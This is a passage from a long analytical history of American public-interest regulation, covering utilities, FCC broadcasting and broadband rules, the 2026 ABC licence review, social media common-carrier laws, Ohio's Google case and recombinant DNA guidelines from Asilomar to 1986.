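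No court or legislature had to approve these changes. The attorney general could have returned to court if AT&T broke its promises, and that threat probably explains why the company sold the shares. But because the promises were informal, the attorney general could also relax them, and the independents had no way to object once the swaps suited most of them.

In 1921 Congress replaced this arrangement with the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. A House committee had concluded that there was "nothing to be gained by local competition", a view close to Vail's. The Commission rarely refused an acquisition. By 1924 it had approved 223 of 234, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, while History of Computer Communications gives 271 of 274.

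### The federal acts of 1935 and 1938

State commissions could not control electricity that crossed a state border. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that neither Rhode Island nor Massachusetts could set the price at which a Providence company sold power to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts. The ruling closely paralleled *Wabash*. Pressure for a federal law grew as the Federal Trade Commission investigated the holding companies that controlled utilities in many states through layers of share ownership. Several holding companies collapsed in the Depression, including Insull's in 1932.

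Congress opened its new regulatory scheme in the Federal Power Act of 1935 with a declaration that the business of transmitting and selling electricity to the public was "affected with a public interest". It used almost the same words for gas in the Natural Gas Act of 1938 and cited the Trade Commission's reports as grounds. Other sections gave powers to the Federal Power Commission:

| | Federal Power Act | Natural Gas Act |
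|---|---|---|
| Declaration of public interest | Section 201(a) | Section 1(a) |
| Federal powers cover | Interstate transmission and wholesale sales | Interstate transport and sales for resale |
| Left mainly to the states | Generating plants, local distribution | Production, local distribution |
| Rates must be just and reasonable | Section 205 | Section 4 |
| Commission may replace an unlawful rate | Section 206 | Section 5 |

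The Commission could have cut a wholesale price even if Congress had omitted both declarations, but without sections 205 and 206 it could at most have complained about electricity rates. The declarations also covered more than the Commission's powers did. Congress declared the whole business of selling electricity to the public, including sales to households, a matter of public interest, but left household rates to the states.

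The phrase "affected with a public interest" still had a purpose in 1935. The Court had decided *Nebbia* only a year earlier, by one vote, and did not discard the public-interest test beyond doubt until *Olsen* in 1941. A legislator who expected a due process challenge had good reason to include the traditional words, since they did no harm and a less sympathetic Court might have required them.

The declaration has had little effect when it conflicted with a specific grant of power. Section 201(a) also limits federal regulation to matters that the states do not regulate, and states have cited this limit to resist federal orders. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court repeated its earlier view that this limit is a policy declaration and cannot override a clear grant of authority.

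### *Hope Natural Gas*

The Hope Natural Gas Company, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold West Virginia gas wholesale to companies in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Cleveland and Akron complained that it charged too much, and in 1942 the Federal Power Commission ordered it to cut its rates by at least $3.6 million a year.

Most of the dispute was about invested capital. The Commission counted what Hope had spent on its interstate property, less depreciation, which came to $33.7 million. A 6.5% return on that was about $2.2 million a year, while Hope was earning at least $5.8 million. Hope wanted its capital valued at $66 million, based on what its system would cost to rebuild, and a return of 8%, or about $5.3 million a year. A federal appeals court set the order aside, partly because the Commission had ignored the property's present value, which judges were supposed to consider under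 *Smyth v. Ames*.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Company* (1944). Justice Douglas refused to base rates on a company's present value because that value itself depends on the rates, a circularity that had troubled rate cases since 1898. Under the new test, "it is the result reached not the method employed which is controlling". Investors should receive a return comparable to that of businesses with similar risks, and enough for the company to keep its credit and raise new capital. A company that challenged a rate now had to show that the rate's overall effect was unjust.

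Justices Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson thought the Commission had considered too few factors. Jackson argued that gas runs out, unlike a railroad's services, so a low price based on old costs might encourage waste. Frankfurter wrote that the Natural Gas Act was founded on the "public interest", which included more than the interests of present investors and customers. West Virginia wanted the Commission to consider the effect of low prices on the state's economy. Douglas replied that Congress had mainly wanted to protect consumers from exploitation by gas companies.

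Frankfurter asked the Commission to weigh the public interest much as German agencies now do under their renewable-energy clause. But German legislators specified which interest officials should favour and by how much, while Congress told the Commission only to make rates just and reasonable.

After *Hope*, utilities kept their constitutional right to a fair return but could seldom win by challenging a commission's calculations. The decision gave regulators more freedom but no formula for setting rates. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis quote the Pennsylvania commission's own guide to setting rates, in which the commission concedes that there is no single correct way to find the right return for shareholders.

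## Broadcasting, broadband and social media, 1927 to 2026

Justice Frankfurter's broad reading of "public interest" in his *Hope* dissent followed an approach the Court had already accepted for radio. Eight months earlier, he had written an opinion giving the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wide powers based on the same words. Congress had put the phrase in an opening declaration in the power and gas acts, but in the radio statute it was the test for granting a licence, so each new commission could decide for itself what the public interest required.

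### Licences and networks

A 1912 law had the Secretary of Commerce license radio stations, but courts held that he could not refuse a licence or make a station keep to its frequency. In July 1926 he gave up and asked stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new ones went on the air over the next seven months and used whatever frequencies they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote that with everybody on the air, "nobody could be heard."

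Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to grant licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The wording resembled that of the certificates that new utilities needed under state law. Congress did not define the phrase, but it forbade the commission to censor programmes. In 1934 it transferred these powers to the new FCC and specified that broadcasters were not common carriers. A station could therefore turn speakers away and charge advertisers what it liked, but its licence lasted three years at most, and it had to satisfy the FCC to get another.

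The ban on censorship did not stop the radio commission from judging stations by what they had already broadcast. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who prescribed medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, reasoning that the commission had reviewed a station's past conduct and had not censored anything in advance. For a station worried about renewal, the effect might have been much the same as censorship.

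The FCC then turned to the networks. At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to a national network, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85% of night-time broadcasting power. Their contracts usually stopped a station from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 the smaller Mutual network bought the exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS stations in places that had no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, so thousands of people could not hear the games. In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licences to stations with these exclusive contracts.

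The networks sued, arguing that the FCC's only job was to prevent interference. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Frankfurter wrote that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the FCC had to choose among applicants. Because applicants could be equally qualified technically, it needed another criterion, and Congress had supplied one, the "public interest". He wrote that Congress had given the FCC "not niggardly, but expansive, powers". The Court also held that denying a licence because of a company's network contracts did not violate its freedom of speech.

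The 1927 Act already let the commission make special rules for network broadcasting, so Congress had foreseen that networks would need control. It had not settled how far that control could go. The commission's network rules led NBC, which ran two networks, to sell one of them in 1943, and the buyer renamed it ABC.

### The fairness doctrine

In 1949 the FCC announced that stations had to cover controversial public issues and give opposing sides a reasonable chance to be heard. This policy, the fairness doctrine, rested on the public-interest standard. The FCC added a rule that let anyone personally attacked by a station during such a discussion reply on air.

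The doctrine reached the Supreme Court in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A preacher on a small Pennsylvania station had attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of the politician Barry Goldwater. The station refused Cook's request for free time to reply, and the FCC ordered it to grant the request. The Court upheld the order without dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to exclusive use of a frequency. Because the government could have made several speakers share one, it could also require a licensee to act partly on behalf of those left without a license. White put listeners' right to hear different views above the broadcaster's right to choose which views to air.

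This argument depended mostly on scarcity. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. Many American cities had only one newspaper by then, so the public might have needed a right of reply in newspapers as much as in broadcasting, but newspapers did not require a licence.

Broadcasters had warned that stations would avoid controversial subjects if covering them meant giving away airtime. Justice White thought this speculative, but wrote that the Court could reconsider if experience bore it out. In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine was discouraging stations from covering controversial subjects, and that cable and new stations had weakened the argument that scarce frequencies justified it. An appeals court ruled in 1986 that Congress had never written the doctrine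 into law. Congress then passed a bill to do so, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987, and the FCC abolished the doctrine in August.

The FCC imposed a nationwide duty on broadcasters under the public-interest standard and removed it under the same standard 38 years later. Congress objected but failed to change the relevant law between 1985 and 1987.

### The review of ABC's licences

Brendan Carr, who became FCC chairman in January 2025, takes a broader view of the public-interest standard. In TV Tech's *FCC’s Carr Says Regulator Wants to ‘Empower Local Broadcasters’*, he argued that the agency had largely stopped enforcing it and should start again. The main tool would be the news distortion policy, which dates from 1969. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out to the Senate that this policy also derives from the standard. It applies only if a station deliberately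 misleads its audience about a significant event, and the FCC found violations in eight cases between 1969 and 2019.

The Intercept (2026) describes how Carr threatened ABC after its comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Carr said the FCC would act if ABC and its owner, Disney, did not: "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended the show that day and brought it back about a week later. The threat was probably not the only cause, because two large owners of local stations had also decided to drop the programme, though one of them was waiting for the FCC to approve a merger. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Carr warned stations running "hoaxes and news distortions" to change course before their licence renewals came up.

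In April the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal early. Their renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). To revoke a licence in mid-term, the FCC generally has to prove serious or repeated violations. At renewal it also asks whether the station has served the public interest, a vaguer test that the early renewals brought forward.

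The FCC's official reason for the review was that Disney's diversity programmes might have discriminated against some employees. But Carr made clear that the review would also cover the stations' public-interest duty, as Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports. The agency had not used its power to demand early renewals in more than half a century.

Carr defends the FCC's actions by appealing to the bargain that *Red Lion* accepted. Broadcasters use airwaves worth billions of dollars without paying, and in return they "have to operate in the public interest" (Noveck (2026), in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). This is a good argument for some duties, but not for punishing one political viewpoint. The fairness doctrine, whatever its faults, applied to conservative and liberal stations alike. *It’s Time for Congress To End the FCC’s Escalating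 War*, from the free-market research group R Street, argues that the public interest standard has become a "loyalty test" that the FCC runs for the White House.

Several former FCC officials asked the agency to repeal its news distortion policy. FCC staff dismissed the petition in June 2026 (Jacobson (2026), in *FCC Media Bureau Head Dismisses ‘News Distortion’ Policy Erasure Ask*). In September, a federal appeals court declined to force the FCC to act, because the petitioners had other remedies (Coats (2026), in *DC Circuit Won't Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy*).

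Disney sued in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review with a preliminary injunction. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that AliKhan counted eleven calls by President Trump in two years for the FCC to take ABC's licences, and found that Carr had treated them as "marching orders". The FCC argued that the suit was premature because the agency had not refused any renewal. AliKhan answered that a review begun in retaliation was itself unlawful, because the possible loss of a licence would deter "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" from speaking.

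ABC's lawyers gave examples of programmes that had already changed. The talk show *The View* stopped inviting political candidates in the months before the 2026 elections, and Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate went on YouTube instead of television. The examples are specific, and the changes came without any formal penalty, though a company suing over intimidation has a strong reason to stress them.

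AliKhan's ruling leaves the public-interest standard in place. She wrote that the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit, as long as it does not punish disfavoured speech. A future commission could still use the standard against a broadcaster if it had legitimate motives or hid improper ones more effectively.

### How agencies usually apply the standard

Judges and scholars have complained for decades that "public interest" can mean whatever an official wants it to mean. The legal scholar Jodi Short tested this complaint for *In Search of the Public Interest* by reading what agencies wrote when they applied the phrase. Short counted about 1,280 uses of it in the United States Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Most accompany a grant of power to an agency, and the Communications Act alone requires the FCC to apply the standard to more than 100 kinds of decision.

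Short took samples of decisions under four statutes, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, lists:

- 35 railroad mergers before the Interstate Commerce Commission, 1923–1999
- 60 transfers of licences in mergers before the FCC, 1943–2019
- 94 mergers before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, 1937–2020
- 87 decisions on water rights by California's water board, 1927–2015

For each decision, Short recorded whether the agency defined the public interest, what it claimed about its own discretion, and which arguments it accepted or rejected. The agencies mostly defined the term openly, based the definition on their statutes and court rulings, and kept to it for long periods. When a definition changed, it was usually because of a new statute or ruling. In most settings, economic arguments were the kind that parties raised and agencies accepted most often. Broader claims about the good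 of the community rarely decided a case, even where the statute told the agency to consider them.

This is good evidence that a vague standard need not produce arbitrary decisions, but it is weaker evidence about broadcasting content. Short chose disputes in which lawyers argue both sides and the agency publishes reasons that a court can review, and those conditions probably explain much of the consistency. Carr's warnings came in interviews and social media posts, which a sample of written decisions cannot include. The FCC's approach to mergers could have stayed stable while its chairman used the same words to pressure newsrooms.

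### Broadband's changes of class

For internet access, Congress used two defined categories instead of a general standard. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company that moves a customer's information without changing it provides a "telecommunications service" and is a common carrier. A company that offers a way to store, process or retrieve information provides an "information service" and is not a common carrier. Broadband companies carry data and also supply tools such as the system that turns a website's name into an address, so lawyers could argue for either category.

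| FCC decision | Broadband's class | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it, 2005 |
| February 2015 | Telecommunications service | Appeals court upheld it, 2016 |
| December 2017 | Information service | Appeals court upheld most of it, 2019 |
| April 2024 | Telecommunications service | Appeals court struck it down, January 2025 |

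The rules the FCC could impose on broadband companies depended on how it classified them. In 2010 it banned them from blocking or discriminating against lawful websites while classifying them as information services. An appeals court threw out most of those rules in 2014 because they treated the companies as common carriers, even though the FCC had classified them as something else. So in 2015 the agency reclassified them as common carriers and banned blocking, slowing traffic and charging websites for priority. It chose not to set prices, although the new classification would have allowed some of the rate control that electricity companies face.

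The votes in 2015, 2017 and 2024 each split three to two along party lines. Courts could approve opposite answers because a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, *Chevron*, told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, so judges had to decide for themselves what the statute meant.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati, ruled on 2 January 2025 that the FCC had no power to impose its 2024 broadband rules. The three judges held that broadband companies provide information services because they give customers the means to retrieve information. A later commission cannot reverse this ruling by a vote. It would need a different court ruling or a new statute.

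Withdrawing the label had also moved some power to the states. California passed its own ban on blocking and paid priority in 2018. The FCC had tried to forbid such state laws, but in 2019 the appeals court held that an agency that disclaims authority over a service generally cannot stop states from regulating it.

Broadband companies had also argued that common-carrier duties violated their freedom of speech. The appeals court rejected this in 2016 because a company that passes on whatever its customers request is not expressing a view. Texas wanted to impose similar duties on companies that do choose what their users see.

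### The Texas law

Texas enacted House Bill 20 in September 2021. The legislature found that social media platforms "function as common carriers, are affected with a public interest", and serve as central forums for public debate. It also found that the largest platforms are common carriers because of their market dominance. The law's requirements applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Those companies could not remove, demote or refuse to pay for posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, with exceptions such as incitement to crime. They also had to publish their moderation policies and hear users' appeals.

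The viewpoint ban would have imposed the same duties without the findings. Texas did not need the phrase to pass the old due process test for price laws either, because courts had abandoned that test by 1941. It needed a defense against a First Amendment challenge, and hoped that common carriers would have less right to choose what they carry. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued.

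Florida had passed a related law a few months earlier that prohibited large platforms from banning political candidates. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, held that most of it was probably unconstitutional. Judge Kevin Newsom compared a platform that removes or ranks posts to a newspaper editor. Platforms had never offered to carry everything, since users had to accept rules about content before joining. If platforms were not already common carriers, he reasoned, a state could not take away their rights "merely by labeling" them common carriers. Justice Field had objected to the Chicago elevator law on much the same grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld it.

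The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law four months later. Judge Andrew Oldham treated the removal of posts as censorship of other people's speech, not as speech by the company. He argued that platforms are quite unlike newspapers because they publish almost everything without looking at it first. On common carriage, he relied on the telegraph and on *Munn*. He reasoned that the platforms were communications firms of great public importance that offered everyone the same terms, and that a company's wish to discriminate should not exempt it from a rule against discrimination.

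The old doctrine partly supported both judges. Waite stressed the lack of individual bargaining and the public's dependence in 1877. But ordering grain elevators to charge less for storage did not compel their owners to speak.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024) the Supreme Court set aside both judgments. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had examined only a few uses of the laws, mainly the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, although NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole. The lower courts had not considered, for example, how the laws would affect direct messages or online marketplaces.

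Justice Elena Kagan, joined by four other justices, went on to correct the Fifth Circuit, writing that choosing and ordering posts for a feed is expression, even if a company includes most of what it receives. Texas had defended the law as a way to correct a bias against conservative views, but Kagan held that a state may not interfere with private speech to improve the balance of ideas. The majority did not discuss whether Texas could call the platforms common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, criticised the omission, and Justice Clarence Thomas wanted the lower courts to take the common-carrier argument seriously.

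The label therefore has no settled legal value for social media. It could still help most with services that carry messages without arranging them, because the justices did not decide the free-speech question for those services. After *Moody*, it is hard to see how the label could help with a curated feed, since the majority reached its view of the Texas law without giving the legislature's findings any weight.

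### Google Search in Ohio

Ohio tried to get a similar result without a statute. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier, so that Google would have to stop favouring its own products in search results. A judge let the claim go ahead in May 2022, and the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) presented this as a national first. The judge had dismissed a second claim, that Google was a public utility, according to Jones Day (2025), which represented Google. In August 2025 he ruled for Google on the common carrier claim as well.

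The state's court of appeals agreed on 8 June 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Under Ohio's common law, a carrier transports other people's property and offers to do so for everyone alike. Judge Andrew King found that Google does neither. It answers a query with a new page, whereas a telephone company delivers the caller's own words. Courts regulate carriers mainly through their prices, and Google charges searchers nothing, so the usual remedy did not fit either. An order about ranking would have to regulate what the page contained.

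Ohio also cited *Munn* and Hale, arguing that a service so many people depend on is affected with a public interest. King accepted that Google has enormous influence, but held that a public interest justifies legislation and does not let a court impose carrier status without a statute. That fits *Munn*, which concerned a statute, better than it fits Hale, whose rule English judges applied to the London Dock Company's warehouses without a statute requiring it.

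King added that the order Ohio wanted would probably violate the First Amendment, because it would force Google to display material that it would otherwise rank lower or leave out. Google had helped develop this argument in 2012, when it commissioned a paper by the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Don Falk, who argued that search results are protected speech. A New York federal court cited the paper in a 2014 case about the search engine Baidu, and King cited that case.

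King suggested that the legislature might still pass narrow laws, for instance to make platforms more transparent. In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, a strongly worded commentary, law professor Goldman finds this advice hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, which warns that carrier status for search would itself trigger First Amendment review. The two are easier to reconcile if the legislature requires disclosure without regulating how results are ranked. The Eleventh Circuit had let most of Florida's disclosure rules stand while it blocked the rules on content. Yost has since left office, and Goldman expects the state to lose interest in the case.

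## Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 moratorium to the 1986 framework

Ohio's claim against Google failed partly because no statute supported it. Eleven American biologists also had no statute behind them when they warned in 1974 that their own research might endanger the public. Rules for the research followed within two years, although Congress never enacted any.

### The Berg letter

In gene splicing, or recombinant DNA work, scientists use enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms so that the pieces can join. They attach the foreign piece to a carrier, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), which takes it into a living cell. The cell then copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides.

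The usual host cell was the bacterium *E. coli*. Many strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and it appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 the journal *Science* published the committee's letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). The signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment:

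- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They conceded that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

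Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and were delaying their own work too. The pause was also short and did not cover most gene splicing.

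### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Capron, who took part, told Michigan Public (2025) that the dangers had prompted the meeting but that most participants were preoccupied with how exciting the work would be.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. Standards would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved. Some experiments would have to wait, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of culture that might make harmful products.

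The NIH adopted these recommendations as interim rules while its new committee drafted longer ones. The final guidelines came out on 23 June 1976. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft study of their environmental impact, describes four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Ordinary laboratory with open benches; the public may enter |
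| P2 | Low | Limited access during experiments; enclosed cabinets for work that makes a lot of spray |
| P3 | Moderate | Laboratory closed off from public areas; air flows inward; no open vessels outside cabinets |
| P4 | High | Sealed building or zone with air locks, showers and treatment of air and waste |

The guidelines combined these levels with biological containment, which meant using strains of *E. coli* that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The NIH graded the strains from EK1 to EK3, so a riskier experiment might need both a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain.

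The NIH also expected foreign genes to slow a bacterium's growth. In its example, altered bacteria make up 90% of a population but grow 10% more slowly than their natural competitors. After 207 generations, which takes less than nine days at one generation an hour, they would make up one in a million. The calculation does not apply if the new gene helps the bacterium, as an antibiotic-resistance gene can, which is why both the letter and the guidelines treated those genes with particular care.

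The 1976 NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Under the Asilomar wording, scientists could have put a harmless segment of the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli* with minimal containment, but the NIH required P3 or P4 containment.

### Funding as a means of enforcement

A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH money. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time, explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that directors had long been able to set conditions for the research they supported. Asilomar gave the agency a first draft of the rules and a reason to use this power, but no new legal power.

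This also explains why private firms were exempt. The NIH was acting as a funder, and a company that paid for its own research had no grant to lose. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the work they financed, but the Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* confirmed that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research.

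The NIH had considered asking for legislation. A law would have covered everyone, but it would have been slow to pass and hard to revise, and the agency expected to revise its rules often.

### The Cambridge ordinance

Once leading biologists had said publicly that their work might be dangerous, people outside biology had grounds to intervene. When Harvard planned a gene-splicing laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council held two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a review board.

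Harvard and MIT agreed to stop P3 work while a board of eight citizens studied the question, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 more. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

The Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It required every gene-splicing experiment in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for it. Experiments at the P3 containment level also had to use bacteria that met at least the EK2 safety standard, and the ordinance banned any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than those allowed under that combination. Institutions had to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and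 try to detect them in workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Cambridge thus turned a funding condition into law for private companies. It used its ordinary public health authority, which did not depend on Asilomar. But the councillors took their standards directly from the NIH, so the declaration's influence on the text is easy to trace.

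Biotechnology companies settled in Cambridge anyway, and other towns nearby copied its rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who found that the people asking for such rules changed from left-wing activists and populist mayors to property developers and the industry's own trade council. A company choosing a site may have preferred a known rule to the risk of a sudden moratorium. Firms also had a strong reason to be near Harvard and MIT, so Cambridge Day overstates the ordinance's role when it says that the ordinance led to the city's biotech boom.

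### Why the federal bills failed

*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978, none of which became law. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had complained that the Asilomar scientists were making public policy in private, sponsored the most ambitious. Under his bill, a federal commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories and fined violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

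Members of the House prepared a simpler bill. Zimmerman's memorandum for a House subcommittee, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, describes a two-year measure that would have applied the NIH's containment rules to everyone, with a civil penalty of $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed the bill. The Kennedy bill and the House bill both got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

Zimmerman reports that Congress, the White House and the NIH all agreed that the NIH safety guidelines were sound and should cover private work. They disagreed about nearly everything else. Universities wanted federal law to override local rules like those of Cambridge, while environmental groups wanted towns to keep the right to set stricter rules. Harvard withdrew its support from one bill after an amendment weakened the override (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). Members of Congress proposed so many amendments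 on minor procedural points that the 1977 bills stalled.

Zimmerman thought readers had misunderstood the bills' "findings" more than any other part. These clauses explained why the public needed protection, and were meant to justify the law and establish its constitutional basis. They would not have been part of the final statute.

Expert opinion was also changing. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were now convinced that the work could be safe and were campaigning against the toughest provisions. In 1978 scientists used the technique to make human insulin, which Spivak and colleagues suggest reduced the demand for regulation. Falling estimates of risk probably did more to defeat the bills than the quarrel over local rules, because Congress would have had good reason to settle that quarrel if it had feared an epidemic.

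The government might have been able to regulate private firms without a new law. In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, proposed using an existing power to issue regulations against the spread of communicable disease. Officials concluded that this would work legally but chose not to do it, because they thought it would set a bad precedent that might lead to the regulation of other activities.

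### Voluntary compliance by companies

Instead, the government gave companies an incentive to comply. From January 1977, inventors who certified compliance with the NIH guidelines could get a decision on a recombinant DNA patent up to six months sooner. They could leave out any part of the guidelines that would expose trade secrets or cost them patent rights. The Commerce Department allowed this because the guidelines required researchers to disclose their plans to the government, and most foreign patent offices might have treated that disclosure as publication and refused a patent.

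*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reported that by 1982 most companies had decided to comply with the guidelines (Johnson, 1982). No federal inspector was checking private laboratories, so this is better evidence of what companies had promised than of what they did. They had reason to promise compliance because Congress was still considering whether to regulate them, and an accident at a firm that had rejected the national safety standard would have been hard to defend.

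### Relaxing the guidelines

Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who would have told them how unlikely the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. But the NIH had not included a procedure for revision, and opponents of the research used environmental law to demand hearings and impact studies. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research. The first revision took two years.

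After that the NIH loosened the rules quickly:

- January 1979: it exempted many experiments that it now judged harmless and reduced containment for others.
- January 1980: it reduced containment for much of the work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies.
- July 1981: it exempted research with K-12.
- April 1982: it rewrote the rules again but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, had proposed a voluntary code. The advisory committee preferred the compulsory version by 17 votes to three.

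The Asilomar participants had said that standards should start high and change with the evidence, which is roughly what happened. Changing a guideline required a published notice, a committee vote and the director's decision, whereas a statute could be changed only by Congress, where the override dispute might have delayed a relaxation just as it had delayed the bills.

### The 1986 framework

The original guidelines banned the deliberate release of altered organisms, but by the 1980s scientists wanted to test some outdoors. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had not adequately studied the environmental effects. Companies were also bringing products to market, and the rules for laboratories did not cover them.

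On 26 June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate and divided products among the agencies that administered those laws. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and certain microbes, and the Department of Agriculture organisms that might harm plants. In principle, officials would judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of the technique used to make it. A drug made with genetically engineered bacteria therefore needed the same kind of approval as any other drug.

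The Agriculture Department announced plans for its own research guidelines that day, and the NIH later used that work in writing containment rules for whole plants and animals (Federal Register, 1994).

The 1986 framework made private firms subject to enforceable rules, but the authority for those rules came from statutes on drugs, pesticides and plant pests that did not mention gene splicing. The scientists' declaration had at most helped to bring the question before officials.

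### Did scientists regulate themselves?

At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of the original conference: a model of self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an elite's self-serving attempt to avoid regulation (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

The 1974 pause supports the first account, since scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do. But Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", and the NIH expected compliance to erode further without sanctions. Self-restraint worked for a while, but then a funder had to enforce it. The absence of any known disaster is weak evidence that the rules worked, because later evidence suggested that most of the experiments were not very dangerous.

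In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy was its approach to self-regulation, which protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. At first, though, Asilomar drew legislators in. Time reported in 1977 that it had set off scare headlines, and Kennedy held his first hearings two months after the conference. The claim that Asilomar forestalled a law is more plausible for 1978, when Congress could do without one because the NIH guidelines already covered most of the research.

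Critics have a stronger case about the agenda. The summary statement deals with containment and does not discuss patents, weapons or changes to human genes. It includes a warning that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but leaves these for later. Commercial interest already existed. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method the previous November, and Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025) that company representatives attended and that researchers were already excited about making drugs such as insulin.

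Weapons were not left out entirely. Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the 1972 treaty against biological weapons covered recombinant DNA, and the agency's lawyer replied in July 1975 that it did. The narrow agenda also made agreement easier, since scientists could settle on air locks and weakened bacteria without agreeing about who should own or profit from the results. But it also left the public with little say in either question.

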